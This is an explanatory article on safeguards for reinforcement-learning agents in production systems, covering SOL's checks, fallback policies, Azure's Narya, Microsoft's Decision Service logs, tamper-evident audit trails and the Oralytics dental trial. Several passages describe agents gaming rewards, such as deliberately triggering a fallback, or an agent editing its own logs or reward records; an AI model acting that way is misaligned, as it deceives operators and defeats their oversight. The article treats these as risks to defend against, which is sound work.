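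The reward depends on the assumption that executing more instructions is good for the customer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is imperfect but found that it works for most well-optimised programs. A program that runs in a tight loop while it waits for something executes many instructions without doing useful work. AssessModel would probably miss this, because it compares rewards and the reward itself is wrong. AssessPerformance, though independent of the model, would probably miss it too, because the core is awake and not stalled.

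### Testing with deliberate faults

Wang and colleagues broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a program that mostly waits for a disk, this raised power draw by 268% compared with a working agent. With AssessModel switched on, the increase was 18%. The same fault did not harm a busy database-like program, because the highest speed was right for it.

They then replaced some of the instruction counts with impossible values. When 5% of the readings were invalid and nothing checked them, performance fell by 17%. With ValidateData, performance did not fall. In a third test, they froze the Model for 30 seconds just as a program finished a batch of work and went idle. An Actuator that waited for the Model kept the idle processor at high speed and used 36% more power. SOL's Actuator stopped waiting after five seconds and used only 3% more.

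These tests ran on one server, with faults that the researchers chose. They show that each safeguard works against the kind of fault it was built for, but not how often such faults occur in a real data centre or what other faults do. For example, all the false readings were outside the possible range. If a core can execute at most four instructions per cycle, the ceiling at 2.3 GHz is 9.2 billion instructions a second. ValidateData would reject anything higher but accept a false reading of 5 billion. The server's processor can run at 2.6 GHz, so the agent never pushed it past its rating. The experiments measured wasted power but not wear.

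### Idle cores and slow memory

SOL's second agent, SmartHarvest, lends a customer's idle processor cores to another virtual machine and has to return them before the customer needs them. It learns to predict demand from past use and isn't a reinforcement learner, but its data have a similar flaw. When a customer is using every available core, the readings don't show whether it needed more. A model that learns from them underestimates demand and lends out too many cores, which produces more such readings.

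ValidateData therefore discards all readings from periods of full use, even though they are accurate. This step kept the increase in the customer's slowest response times well below 10%, compared with up to 40% without it. The safeguards needed little extra code, as the SOL version has 1,990 lines and the original had 1,900.

SmartMemory, the third agent, decides which data to keep in fast, expensive memory and which to move to slower, cheaper memory. Its target is to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from the fast memory. It scans records of recent accesses to find out which regions of memory are busy, but each scan can slow the customer's programs. The agent uses Thompson sampling to learn how often to scan each region, from every 300 milliseconds to every 9.6 seconds.

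If the agent scans a region too rarely, the region looks less busy than it is. AssessModel guards against this by scanning a random 10% of regions at the fastest rate, which provides data unaffected by the agent's choices. If the agent's scanning rates would have missed more than 25% of accesses, SOL switches to a default that moves only the least busy 5% of regions. AssessPerformance uses separate hardware counters. When more than 20% of accesses go to slow memory, Mitigate immediately brings back the 100 busiest regions, or as many as fit.

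Wang and colleagues tested SmartMemory on a deliberately difficult workload that ran for 150 seconds, slept for 80 and then started again. The agent met its target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the Actuator's safeguard, it recovered quickly from brief lapses. But when the model stayed inaccurate for several epochs, the agent took minutes to recover by bringing regions back. AssessModel prevented this slow recovery by withholding the bad predictions.

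### Better measures and wider checks

*SmartOClock*, a later Microsoft design for overclocking, stopped using the instruction count. Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) found that outside measurements are a poor guide to what a customer needs. One service in their tests met its response-time target at high processor use, while another missed its target at low use. SmartOClock lets customers specify when they want a higher speed, such as when responses become slow or at a busy time of day.

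SmartOClock also gives each processor a budget for wear, such as overclocking for 10% of its time over five years, and refuses requests once the current allowance has run out. SmartOverclock had no such hard limit. If it picks each of its three speeds equally often when it explores, exploration alone would overclock the processor 6.7% of the time and use up two-thirds of such a budget.

SmartOClock explores in small steps. A server that needs more power raises its power allowance by, for example, 20 watts and waits 30 seconds. If the server receives a warning that its rack's total power is near the limit, it undoes the last increase and waits longer before trying again. Stojkovic and colleagues tested the design on 36 servers, where it cut the slowest response times by 9% and energy use by 10% compared with a system that adds or removes virtual machines.

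In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that SOL ties each check to a single agent. Two agents could each stay within their own limits while together making a customer's programs unacceptably slow. The researchers propose rules that apply to the whole operating system, each specifying a property to maintain, when to check it and what to do if it doesn't hold.

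Saxena and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which storage devices will respond slowly, so the system can send requests to a faster copy of the data. Once a second, a rule checks whether the model has sent more than 5% of requests to a slow device by mistake, and disables the model if it has. In their test, the average delay fell after the rule disabled the model. The published rule has no condition for turning the model back on, whereas SOL restores a model when it passes its check again. Saxena and colleagues also warn that several rules can trigger one another, so that the system alternates between breaking one rule and breaking another.

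Critics also complain that SOL leaves developers a lot of work, because someone has to write every assessment function. Wang and colleagues argue that this effort saves trouble in production. The newer rules would automate some of the coding, but a person would often still have to choose the threshold, such as 5%.

### Training wheels

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes "training wheels", a method that switches to a fallback policy when the system enters an unsafe state, regardless of how good the model is. The fallback policy stays in control until the system has recovered, whereas a shield corrects individual actions.

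They tested the idea on a simulated load balancer, which distributes requests among ten servers of different speeds. For each request, the agent picks a server and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate request to another server. Duplicates help when the first server is slow, but they add work, and too many can overwhelm the system. The reward for each step is minus the elapsed time multiplied by the number of unfinished requests.

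The state is safe while every queue has fewer than 100 requests. When a queue reaches 100, the fallback policy takes over and sends each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicating it. The fallback stays in use until all the queues are empty, which always happens eventually if requests arrive more slowly than the servers together can process them.

While the fallback policy is in control, the agent also receives a penalty equal to having another 500 requests waiting. Without this penalty, it would learn to trigger the fallback on purpose. An untrained agent acts at random and does worse than the fallback policy, so the quickest way for it to earn more reward is to overfill a queue and let the fallback take over. The agent would then get stuck relying on constant emergencies, which no operator would accept, and never learn to balance the load.

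The researchers changed the workload three times without warning, once by doubling the rate of requests. Each change soon pushed a queue past 100 and triggered the fallback. Queues stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds while the agent adapted. An agent without the fallback failed within the first 1% of the experiment because its queues grew without limit. After adapting, the protected agent had response times 9.8% lower than the best fixed rule on one workload and 11.5% lower on another.

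Mao and colleagues also prove that keeping an agent out of a set of bad states doesn't change its best policy if the best unrestricted policy never enters those states. The proof doesn't cover the harder case, where the highest-reward policy passes through states that the operator forbids.

Mao and colleagues' learning algorithm can use only data from the agent's own actions, so it discards data collected under the fallback policy. Q-learning can also learn from actions that another rule chose, which suits SOL's practice of training a model while default predictions are in use. A bigger limitation of training wheels is that they need a fallback policy known to be safe. Load balancers have one, but Mao and colleagues point out that self-driving cars do not.

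In *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025) describe a newer version that uses the learner's own estimate of future reward to decide when to switch policies. They prove that the combination still reaches its goal if the fallback policy does. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) tests the wrapper on a simulated pendulum with a well-trained policy that reached the goal in 77% of runs. In its conservative setting, the wrapper reached the goal every time and scored −215, compared with −341 for the learned policy alone and −373 for the fallback alone. However, the fallback policy chose 88% of the actions. A guarantee of reaching the goal is also weaker than a guarantee of staying safe along the way.

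*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends the learned action with the safe one, which avoids a sudden switch at the edge of the safe region.

### Narya

Microsoft has tested some of these ideas in production. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which had by then been running in Azure for 15 months. Narya predicts which servers are about to fail and chooses a response. It can stop placing new virtual machines on a server, move existing ones elsewhere, restart the server's operating system or do nothing.

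Azure previously used one fixed plan for every predicted failure. The plan blocked new virtual machines from the server, moved the existing ones it could, waited seven days, forced out the rest and sent the server for repair. This disrupted customers needlessly when the prediction was wrong, and about one in five of Narya's predictions is wrong.

Narya learns from how many times customers' virtual machines are interrupted in the 10 to 30 days after each response, including on any servers they were moved to. For some types of failure, it runs an A/B test, which assigns responses at random in fixed proportions until one is clearly better. For others, it uses Thompson sampling, which adjusts the probability of choosing each response as results come in.

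In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it handled by an estimated 26% compared with the fixed plan. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35%. The 26% figure covers nine experiments of both types, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the reduction.

Narya's engineers restrict what it can learn to do in several ways:

- It chooses only from responses that engineers have defined, and they ban some of these for particular failures.
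- It ignores the learned policy until there are enough observations, and uses the A/B test's probabilities instead. It also does this if the learned model is unavailable.
- Each response can have a minimum and a maximum probability.
- Rate limits prevent Narya from taking too many servers out of use at once.

The minimum number of observations protects against freak events. In April 2020, a chain of failures caused 106 interruptions on one server that Narya had decided to leave alone. Ignoring the extra weight it gives recent data, Narya estimates a response's average interruptions per server as (1 + interruptions) / (1 + servers). Suppose a response has led to two interruptions per server. One more server with 106 interruptions would raise the estimate from 1.9 to 10.6 if Narya had data from only 10 servers, but from 2.0 to 2.5 if it had data from 200.

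The minimum probability keeps Narya from abandoning a response too early. For one type of storage fault, doing nothing looked best at first, but moving virtual machines away became better in late March. Narya detected the change because it was still trying both responses. When Levy and colleagues simulated another type of fault without the safeguards, the learner settled on a single response in 27% of runs, and in some of those runs it was the worst response.

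Outdated prediction rules still sometimes flagged many healthy servers in a short time. Some decisions also hurt customers in ways that the count of interruptions did not include, so Narya could improve its reward while making the service worse. The team began monitoring customers' support tickets as a separate measure of harm. They also kept people involved in reviewing the results because they knew their measure of customer impact was incomplete.

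Narya's successor, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, began operating in 2024 and adds contextual bandits, which can take each server's circumstances into account. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the system has cut reboots by a further 36% or more. It also covers more types of failure and speeds up repairs, so the better learning algorithm may explain only some of the improvement.

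## Microsoft's Decision Service: logs that can be replayed

SOL's checks and defaults act while an agent is running. Engineers also need to work out afterwards why an agent made a particular choice and whether a different policy would have done better, which they can do only if the system kept the right records. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system designed around such records. It is a general-purpose contextual bandit that developers can add to a website or another application. MSN, Microsoft's news site, used it to choose the stories at the top of its home page.

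### Explore, log, learn, deploy

The service runs in a loop of four steps:

- **Explore.** A software library inside the application receives the context and picks an action at random, using probabilities set by the current policy. On MSN, it explored 33% of the time by choosing evenly among all the stories. With ten stories, the favourite would have a probability of about 0.70 and each of the others 0.033.
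- **Log.** The library immediately records the context, the action and its propensity under a unique event key. The application later reports the reward with the same key, and a separate program joins the two.
- **Learn.** A learner updates the policy as complete records arrive.
- **Deploy.** The learner saves new versions of the policy, and the library downloads them. MSN got a new version every five minutes.

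Agarwal and colleagues had seen earlier systems fail in ways that were hard to trace. Some never explored, so they had no data on the actions they rejected. Others saved a reference to a database entry instead of the context itself, and another process changed the entry before the learner read it. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system would log the editors' story with the probability of choosing the story it had replaced. Systems also became outdated as the news changed, and few teams could reproduce a live run to find out what had gone wrong.

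To measure the effect of bad records, the researchers corrupted part of a day's MSN log and trained a policy on it. They then estimated the policy's performance from the corrupted records and from intact ones. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other. They differed by a factor of 3 when 10% of the actions were overridden without correcting the propensities, and by a factor of 8.7 when the context included a marker for the chosen action, which a policy can't know before it chooses. These factors measure the error in the estimates, not how much worse the policies were.

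In a two-week A/B test on MSN, the service raised the share of visitors who clicked in one part of the page by more than 25% over the editors' ordering. The gain was 5.3% in another part with ten times the traffic. Complex, a media company, got over 30% more clicks than with its editors' choices, and the advertising company TrackRevenue earned 18% more than with a bandit that ignored context. Continuing to learn was important for news. A policy trained on one day of MSN data and then frozen got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained that day, and 46% as many the day after.

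A policy that maximises clicks might fill a page with clickbait. MSN therefore also tracked visits per user and visit length, which the reward did not include, and both held steady or improved. Editors could still override the policy by locking a story.

### Reproducing a past decision

Replay can mean reproducing a decision that the system made (exact replay) or estimating how a different policy would have done in the same situations (counterfactual evaluation).

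To replay a decision exactly, an engineer loads the policy version that made it, gives it the same context, runs the same code and repeats the random draw. Suppose the policy gave story A a probability of 0.9 and story B 0.1, and the software shows B when it draws a number above 0.9. If it drew 0.93, it showed B. Without repeating the draw, the engineer can confirm that B was possible but not that the software chose correctly.

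Software usually generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The Decision Service starts a new generator for each decision, with a seed made from the event key and the application's ID, so engineers can replay any decision on its own. If all decisions shared one generator, engineers would first have to repeat every earlier draw.

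They may also need to reproduce the learning that led to the policy. The service records any changes to the learning settings and the order in which the learner processed events, because each update builds on the previous one. Agarwal and colleagues found several faults by looking for the point where an offline run departed from the live one. Some were lost data, and another was a bug in the learning software that had changed the range of rewards the model could predict. The team had not yet tested exact replay with the learning spread across several machines.

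*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a log that looked complete but lacked some of the data the algorithm had used. HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, sometimes had to decide before a participant's latest step count arrived, so it used an estimate. When the real count came, the system overwrote the estimate. The researchers then had better data about the participant but could not reconstruct the decision. In MiWaves, a trial that aims to reduce cannabis use, the team fixed a bug that had made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They recorded the new code version, so they know which decisions came from the faulty one.

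The Decision Service became a commercial product. Microsoft released a public preview called Custom Decision Service in May 2017, and Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that this led to Azure Personalizer. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources in September 2023 and scheduled the service to retire on 1 October 2026. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* recommends that customers move to learning-loop, an open-source replacement.

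Personalizer could evaluate alternative policies from its logs, but it was less suited to exact replay than the original Decision Service. According to Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer*, Personalizer continually overwrote its models and did not automatically save old versions. A customer who wanted to reproduce last month's decisions would have needed to save the models separately.

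### What a log entry needs

Counterfactual evaluation needs only the context, action, reward and propensity. An entry that also supports exact replay needs more:

| Field | What is lost without it |
|---|---|
| Event key | Nobody can match the reward to the decision |
| Time of the decision | Engineers can't reconstruct the order of events or tell whether a reward came in time |
| Context as the policy received it, including filled-in values | Exact replay fails, and evaluation may get another policy's choice wrong |
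| Actions available | Evaluation may credit a policy with an action it could not have taken |
| Action proposed and action executed | Engineers can't tell the policy's choices from overrides |
| Propensity of the executed action | Estimates for other policies become biased, unless engineers can recompute it |
| Policy version | Nobody knows which policy to load |
| Code version, including code that prepares the inputs | The same inputs may lead to a different decision, and engineers can't tell which decisions a bug affected |
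| Random seed | Engineers can recompute the probabilities but not the draw |
| Reward, its arrival time and whether it is a default | The agent can't learn from the decision, or a missing reward looks like a real zero |

The versions are useful only if the operator keeps the policies and code they refer to. The whole record is also worth testing before anyone needs it. In the MiWaves and Oralytics trials, researchers recreated the policy updates from stored data and checked that they matched the live system's logs.

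### Estimating how another policy would have done

The simplest method of counterfactual evaluation is inverse propensity scoring. For N logged decisions, it estimates the average reward of a policy π as

V(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} rₜ / pₜ.

Here xₜ is the context of decision t, aₜ is the logged action, rₜ is its reward and pₜ is its propensity. The term 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} equals 1 if π would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the propensity makes up for the times the system took a different action. An action with a propensity of 0.1 appears in about a tenth of the decisions where it was available, so each appearance counts ten times.

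Suppose a website made 1,000 decisions. It showed option A 900 times, with a propensity of 0.9, and got 45 clicks. It showed option B 100 times, with a propensity of 0.1, and got 8 clicks. The estimates for always showing one option are:

- A: (45 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.05
- B: (8 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.08

B looks better. But if the software logs B's propensity as 0.2, B's estimate falls to (8 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.04, and A looks better. A developer could easily make this mistake by logging the exploration rate instead of the propensity. If the website explores 20% of the time by choosing evenly between the two options, the exploration rate is 0.2, but B's propensity is 0.1.

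A simple test can catch the error. The sum of 1/p over all the decisions that showed B should roughly equal the total number of decisions. The correct propensity gives 100 / 0.1 = 1,000, while the wrong one gives only 500.

In this example, propensities aren't needed, because every visitor had the same chance of seeing B and dividing clicks by showings would give the same estimates. That shortcut can fail when the policy treats visitors differently. Suppose 500 keen readers click on 10% of whatever they see and 500 casual readers click on 2%. The policy shows B to 80% of the keen readers and 20% of the casual ones, and A to the rest. B gets 42 clicks from 500 showings and A gets 18 from 500, so B appears more than twice as good, although the options are equally good. Weighting by propensity gives the correct estimates, which are (40 / 0.8 + 2 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.06 for B and (10 / 0.2 + 8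 / 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.06 for A.

Engineers can replace the reward in the formula with any other outcome they have logged. Suppose A's 900 showings led to 9 complaints and B's 100 led to 3. The estimated complaint rates are 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B. If the operator accepts at most 0.02, the policy with the most clicks is unacceptable, and engineers can learn this from the log before anyone releases the policy.

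The same records can also help evaluate many policies, whereas an A/B test uses each visitor to test only one. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of evaluating a billion policies with as much data as 21 A/B tests would need. For Complex, they used logged data to find a better exploration method and learning rate without another live experiment. But the estimates predict future performance only while conditions stay similar, and a news site's log soon goes out of date.

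### Small propensities

Rare actions make the estimates noisy. For a policy that always takes the same action and earns a reward of 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimate is

√((μ/p − μ²) / N),

where μ is the true average reward. Using the estimates above in place of the true values gives about 0.007 for A and 0.028 for B. The gap of 0.03 between the two options has a standard error of about 0.029, so B's lead could easily be chance.

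If B's propensity were 0.01, the website would show it about ten times in 1,000 decisions. Each click would add 0.1 to the estimate, and the standard error would be 0.089, which is larger than the click rate. If the propensity were zero, the log would contain no evidence about B.

Operators can avoid very small propensities by setting a minimum, as the salt trial and Narya do, although this reduces the reward somewhat. Analysts can also cap the weight 1/p, but this biases the estimate. With a cap of 5, B's estimate would fall to 0.04, the same wrong answer as before.

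A doubly robust estimator also reduces the noise. It starts with a model's prediction of the reward for each decision and uses the propensities only to correct the model's errors. When the predictions are good, the corrections are small, so the estimate varies less. Even if the predictions are bad, the estimate remains unbiased as long as the propensities are right.

The problem is worse for agents whose actions affect later situations, because the evaluation must then cover whole sequences of actions. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each with a propensity of 0.5, the sequence has a propensity of about 0.001 and a weight of 1,024.

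### Checking the results continuously

The Decision Service updates its estimates within seconds. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using these estimates to trigger alerts or to roll back a policy that performs worse than a trusted one, and several customers planned to add alerts. Their formula for the uncertainty assumes a fixed set of data, so it doesn't cover cases where an engineer or program keeps checking and acts as soon as the result looks clear.

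An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. Checking it ten times, each after an equal amount of new data, raises the chance of at least one miss to about 19%. With unlimited checks, a miss is certain. An automatic rollback that used such intervals would eventually remove a policy that was working well.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value, so anyone can check at any time. One way to build it uses imaginary bets. To test the claim that B's true click rate is at most 0.05, start with $1 and after each decision multiply the total by

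1 + λ(z − 0.05).

Here z is r/p if the website showed B and 0 otherwise, and λ is a small number chosen before the decision. If the claim is true, z averages no more than 0.05, so the money doesn't grow on average and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches $20, however many times they have checked.

With λ = 0.05, each click on B multiplies the money by about 1.5, and every other decision multiplies it by 0.9975. After the 1,000 decisions in the example, the total is about $2.10, far too little to reject the claim. If clicks continued at the same rate, the total would reach $20 after about 4,000 decisions. Repeating the test for other click rates gives a lower confidence bound, which is the smallest rate not yet rejected.

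This method suits learning agents because it still works when the policy changes between decisions, as long as the system logs each propensity correctly. But it assumes that B's true click rate stays the same.

### From a log to an audit trail

An auditor needs evidence that nobody, including the agent, has changed the log. A bandit that picks news stories can't edit its own records, but an agent that runs commands on a computer might be able to. A separate program should therefore write the log, using credentials the agent doesn't have. The same applies to the reward records, because an agent that could edit them could raise its reward without doing its job.

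To make tampering detectable, the logging program can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes unpredictably if the data change. The code for entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i),

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code. If someone alters entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither do any of the codes after it.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes to hide a change. If the operator regularly sends the latest code to an outside party, such as an auditor, changing entries from before the last handover would produce a mismatch. A related structure called a Merkle tree combines the codes in pairs until one remains, which lets an auditor check a single entry in a log of a million using about 20 codes. Neither method can detect an entry that was already wrong when the program wrote it, such as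 one with an incorrect propensity.

A secure log can still be incomplete. *SENTINEL-RL*, by Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), describes an agent that investigates suspicious logins on a company network. Its "immutable" audit log contains the state of the network, the action, the time and the policy version. The paper does not list a propensity or a random seed, so an engineer would have to recompute the propensities from saved policies before using the log to evaluate another policy.

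### Waiting for the reward

Rewards often arrive long after the decision. The logging program should add each reward as a new entry with the same event key, since editing the original entry would break the chain of codes.

The Decision Service waits for a fixed time before it passes a decision to the learner. On MSN, the wait is ten minutes, and a story with no click by then gets the default reward. The service waits the full time even if the click comes immediately, because otherwise stories that attract quick clicks would look better than they are. When Agarwal and colleagues moved the clicks on the two most popular stories ahead of the others, the predicted performance was 1.3 times the tested performance. With a learning rate that never shrank, the factor was 1.7.

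The operator has to keep the log at least until the rewards arrive. Personalizer deleted its records after seven days by default, which is long enough for clicks on news stories. Narya counts interruptions for 10 to 30 days after each response, so the decision would be deleted from a seven-day log before its reward was known. Investigations can take much longer, and some laws set a minimum period for keeping records.

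### When someone asks for deletion

Privacy law can require the operator to delete a person's data, which conflicts with keeping a complete log. Removing an entry breaks the chain of codes and makes that decision impossible to replay. It can also prevent engineers from reproducing any later version of the policy, because the deleted data helped to train it.

One solution is to store personal data separately and put only a code for it in the permanent log. The operator can then delete the data and leave the chain intact. The code needs to be calculated from the data and a secret random number, which the operator deletes along with the data. In the salt trial, for example, all the contexts fit in a table, so without the secret number anyone could calculate the code for each context and find the match.

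Another option is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Lawyers may disagree about whether this counts as deletion. In both cases, the log can still show that a decision was made, but nobody can replay that decision. If the people who ask for deletion behave differently from everyone else, counterfactual estimates also become biased.

Microsoft told Personalizer's customers not to send user IDs, which reduces the privacy risk but makes it hard to find one person's records. The deletion controls Microsoft describes can remove records by age or clear the whole log, but not delete only one person's data. Clearing the log leaves the trained model in place, so customers have to reset it separately.

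### Can language models be replayed exactly?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Saving the random seed should make a random pick repeatable. But the same model can produce different text from the same input even when the software always picks the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of this by the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs.

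The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

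*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how small numerical differences can change the text a model writes. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model continued with "have" instead. Changing the type or number of chips had similar effects. Doing the calculations with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the differences, but it takes more computation.

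Engineers can also force the chips to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines did this and got 1,000 identical outputs from a smaller model, with a 61.5% slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models, with an average slowdown of 34%. The team also made reinforcement learning repeatable, and two separate training runs produced identical curves. At release, the method did not support models that send each token through only some of their parts, a common design for large models.

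In SGLang, one request that needs exact repeatability slows all the others in its batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a 56% drop in the total output of a batch of 11 requests. Its alternative generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed no redoing. Operators can limit the check to requests they may later have to audit.

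Exact replay also depends on the hardware. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly, but a different type of chip gave slightly different numbers. An operator who wants to replay decisions years later may need to keep old hardware as well as old models. Customers who use a model over the internet have less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets them set a seed and provides a code that helps track changes in its system, but warns that identical requests may still give different outputs. Replaying the decisions of an agent that browses the web also requires a copy of every page it read, because the pages may change.

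An auditor can learn a lot without exact replay. Karvonen and colleagues feed the logged text to a trusted copy of the model and check, token by token, whether the copy would have made the same choice with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match when the system is working properly. A single mismatch is weak evidence of a problem, because rounding alone can cause it. The method can reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider used a heavily compressed version of the model.

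Rounding also affects counterfactual evaluation. The propensity of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small errors can multiply. If an engineer recomputed the token probabilities for a 500-token answer and each was 1% too high, the propensity would be about 145 times too large. Real errors partly cancel out, but it is safest to log each token's probability when the model chooses it.

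## The Oralytics dental trial: monitoring and fallback in use

Complete records matter most when nobody can collect the data again, as in a clinical trial. Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, whose learning agent decides when to prompt them about brushing their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days. Twice a day, the agent decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

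A faulty agent could send participants too many prompts or too few, and it could also ruin the data. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "algorithm fidelity" for an agent's ability to safeguard participants and keep the data usable for scientists after the trial.

### The reward and the shared policy

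Each participant received an electric toothbrush that records how long they brush and how long they press too hard. The reward for each decision, in seconds, is

R = min(B − P, 180) − C,

where B is the brushing time, P is the time spent pressing too hard and C is a charge for sending a prompt. The maximum of 180 gives the agent no reason to encourage excessive brushing.

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts 80 from the agent's reward for a prompt if the participant averaged more than 111 seconds of brushing over the past week and received prompts at more than about half of the decisions. It subtracts another 40 if they received prompts at more than about 80% of decisions, however well they brush. Suppose a participant averages 120 seconds and has received prompts at 60% of decisions. Even if another prompt raised their brushing to the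 maximum of 180 seconds, the gain of 60 would be smaller than the penalty of 80, so the agent should learn not to send it.

The penalty stands in for the fatigue that too many prompts can cause, a delayed effect that a contextual bandit doesn't account for. The team first set both penalties to 100, then lowered them after a nine-person pilot study showed no sign of this fatigue, though they didn't much trust such a small study.

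All participants shared one policy, which the agent updated every Sunday at 4:04 a.m. using everyone's data. A separate policy for each person might have suited them better eventually, but the agent would have had only 140 noisy decisions per person to learn from. When Trella and colleagues later simulated both designs, the shared policy averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing and the separate policies averaged 69.4. Daily updates had made little difference in earlier simulations, and weekly updates made the later statistical analysis easier.

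### From an estimate to a probability

Like the salt trial's agent, Oralytics uses Thompson sampling, but it has only one spread of plausible values, for how much a prompt would help in the current context. The context includes the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the participant opened the app the day before. Ordinary Thompson sampling would draw a value at random from this spread and send the prompt if the value was above zero, so the probability of a prompt would be the share of the spread above zero.

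Oralytics replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a smooth function. If x is the benefit in seconds of reward, the function is

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5e^(−0.515x)).

It gives 0.30 for no benefit, 0.63 for 5 seconds and 0.78 for 10 seconds, and it always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. (The design document has a 3 in place of the 5 at one point, but only 5 produces the 0.30 it states for zero benefit.)

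The agent sends a prompt with probability equal to the average of ρ(x) over the whole spread. As a simplified example, suppose the benefit is equally likely to be −5, 5 or 10 seconds. The corresponding values of ρ are 0.21, 0.63 and 0.78, so the probability is 0.54. Ordinary Thompson sampling would give 0.67, because two of the three possible benefits are positive.

The smooth function matters most when a prompt has no effect. Ordinary Thompson sampling then never settles on a probability of sending the prompt, because random variation in the data determines whether most of the distribution of the estimated effect lies above or below zero. Repeating the trial could therefore produce a very different policy. With the smooth function, the probability approaches 0.30 as the data accumulate.

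### What the bounds protect

An unwanted message about toothbrushing does little harm, so the bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of a prompt are mainly there to help researchers estimate its effect. As in the salt trial, they need decisions both with and without a prompt to do this. For a given precision, the number of decisions they need is roughly proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a prompt. At 0.95, the salt trial's cap, they need more than three times as many as at 0.8. The bounds also keep every propensity large enough for the kind of counterfactual evaluation that Microsoft's Decision Service performs.

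This protection reduces reward somewhat. If the agent were certain that a prompt added 5 seconds, always sending it would earn the most reward. The cap of 0.8 alone would lose 1 second per decision on average, and the smooth function, which sends the prompt only 63% of the time, would lose 1.8 seconds. Trella and colleagues also tested a function ten times as steep. It did better in 11 of 12 simulated settings, but never by more than 0.3 seconds, and they chose the gentler function because it would give the later analysis more statistical power.

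Bounds on the probability of sending a prompt don't limit how many prompts a person gets. If someone's probability stayed at 0.8, they would receive all 14 possible prompts in about 4% of weeks. At 0.2, they would receive none in about 4% of weeks. Staff therefore also checked the number of prompts each day. A later analysis found that participants received prompts in 34.3% of the trial's half-day periods.

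### Fixing everything beforehand

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. The agent is part of the treatment, so if engineers had kept adjusting it, other scientists couldn't have repeated the trial or known what treatment the participants received. The policy could change every Sunday, but the team had to minimise changes to the procedure that produced it, so they fixed the reward, the learning formula, the bounds and the response to each kind of failure before the trial began.

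Ghosh and colleagues draw the same lesson from Oralytics and two other health apps in their 2025 workflow paper. They recommend agents that can run without manual adjustment and learning methods whose behaviour stays stable. Oralytics updates its model with an exact formula, so nobody has to tune it mid-trial or decide whether a search for the best fit has run long enough. Ghosh and colleagues also advise keeping the live system separate from the development system, because otherwise a half-tested change could enter a trial without being logged.

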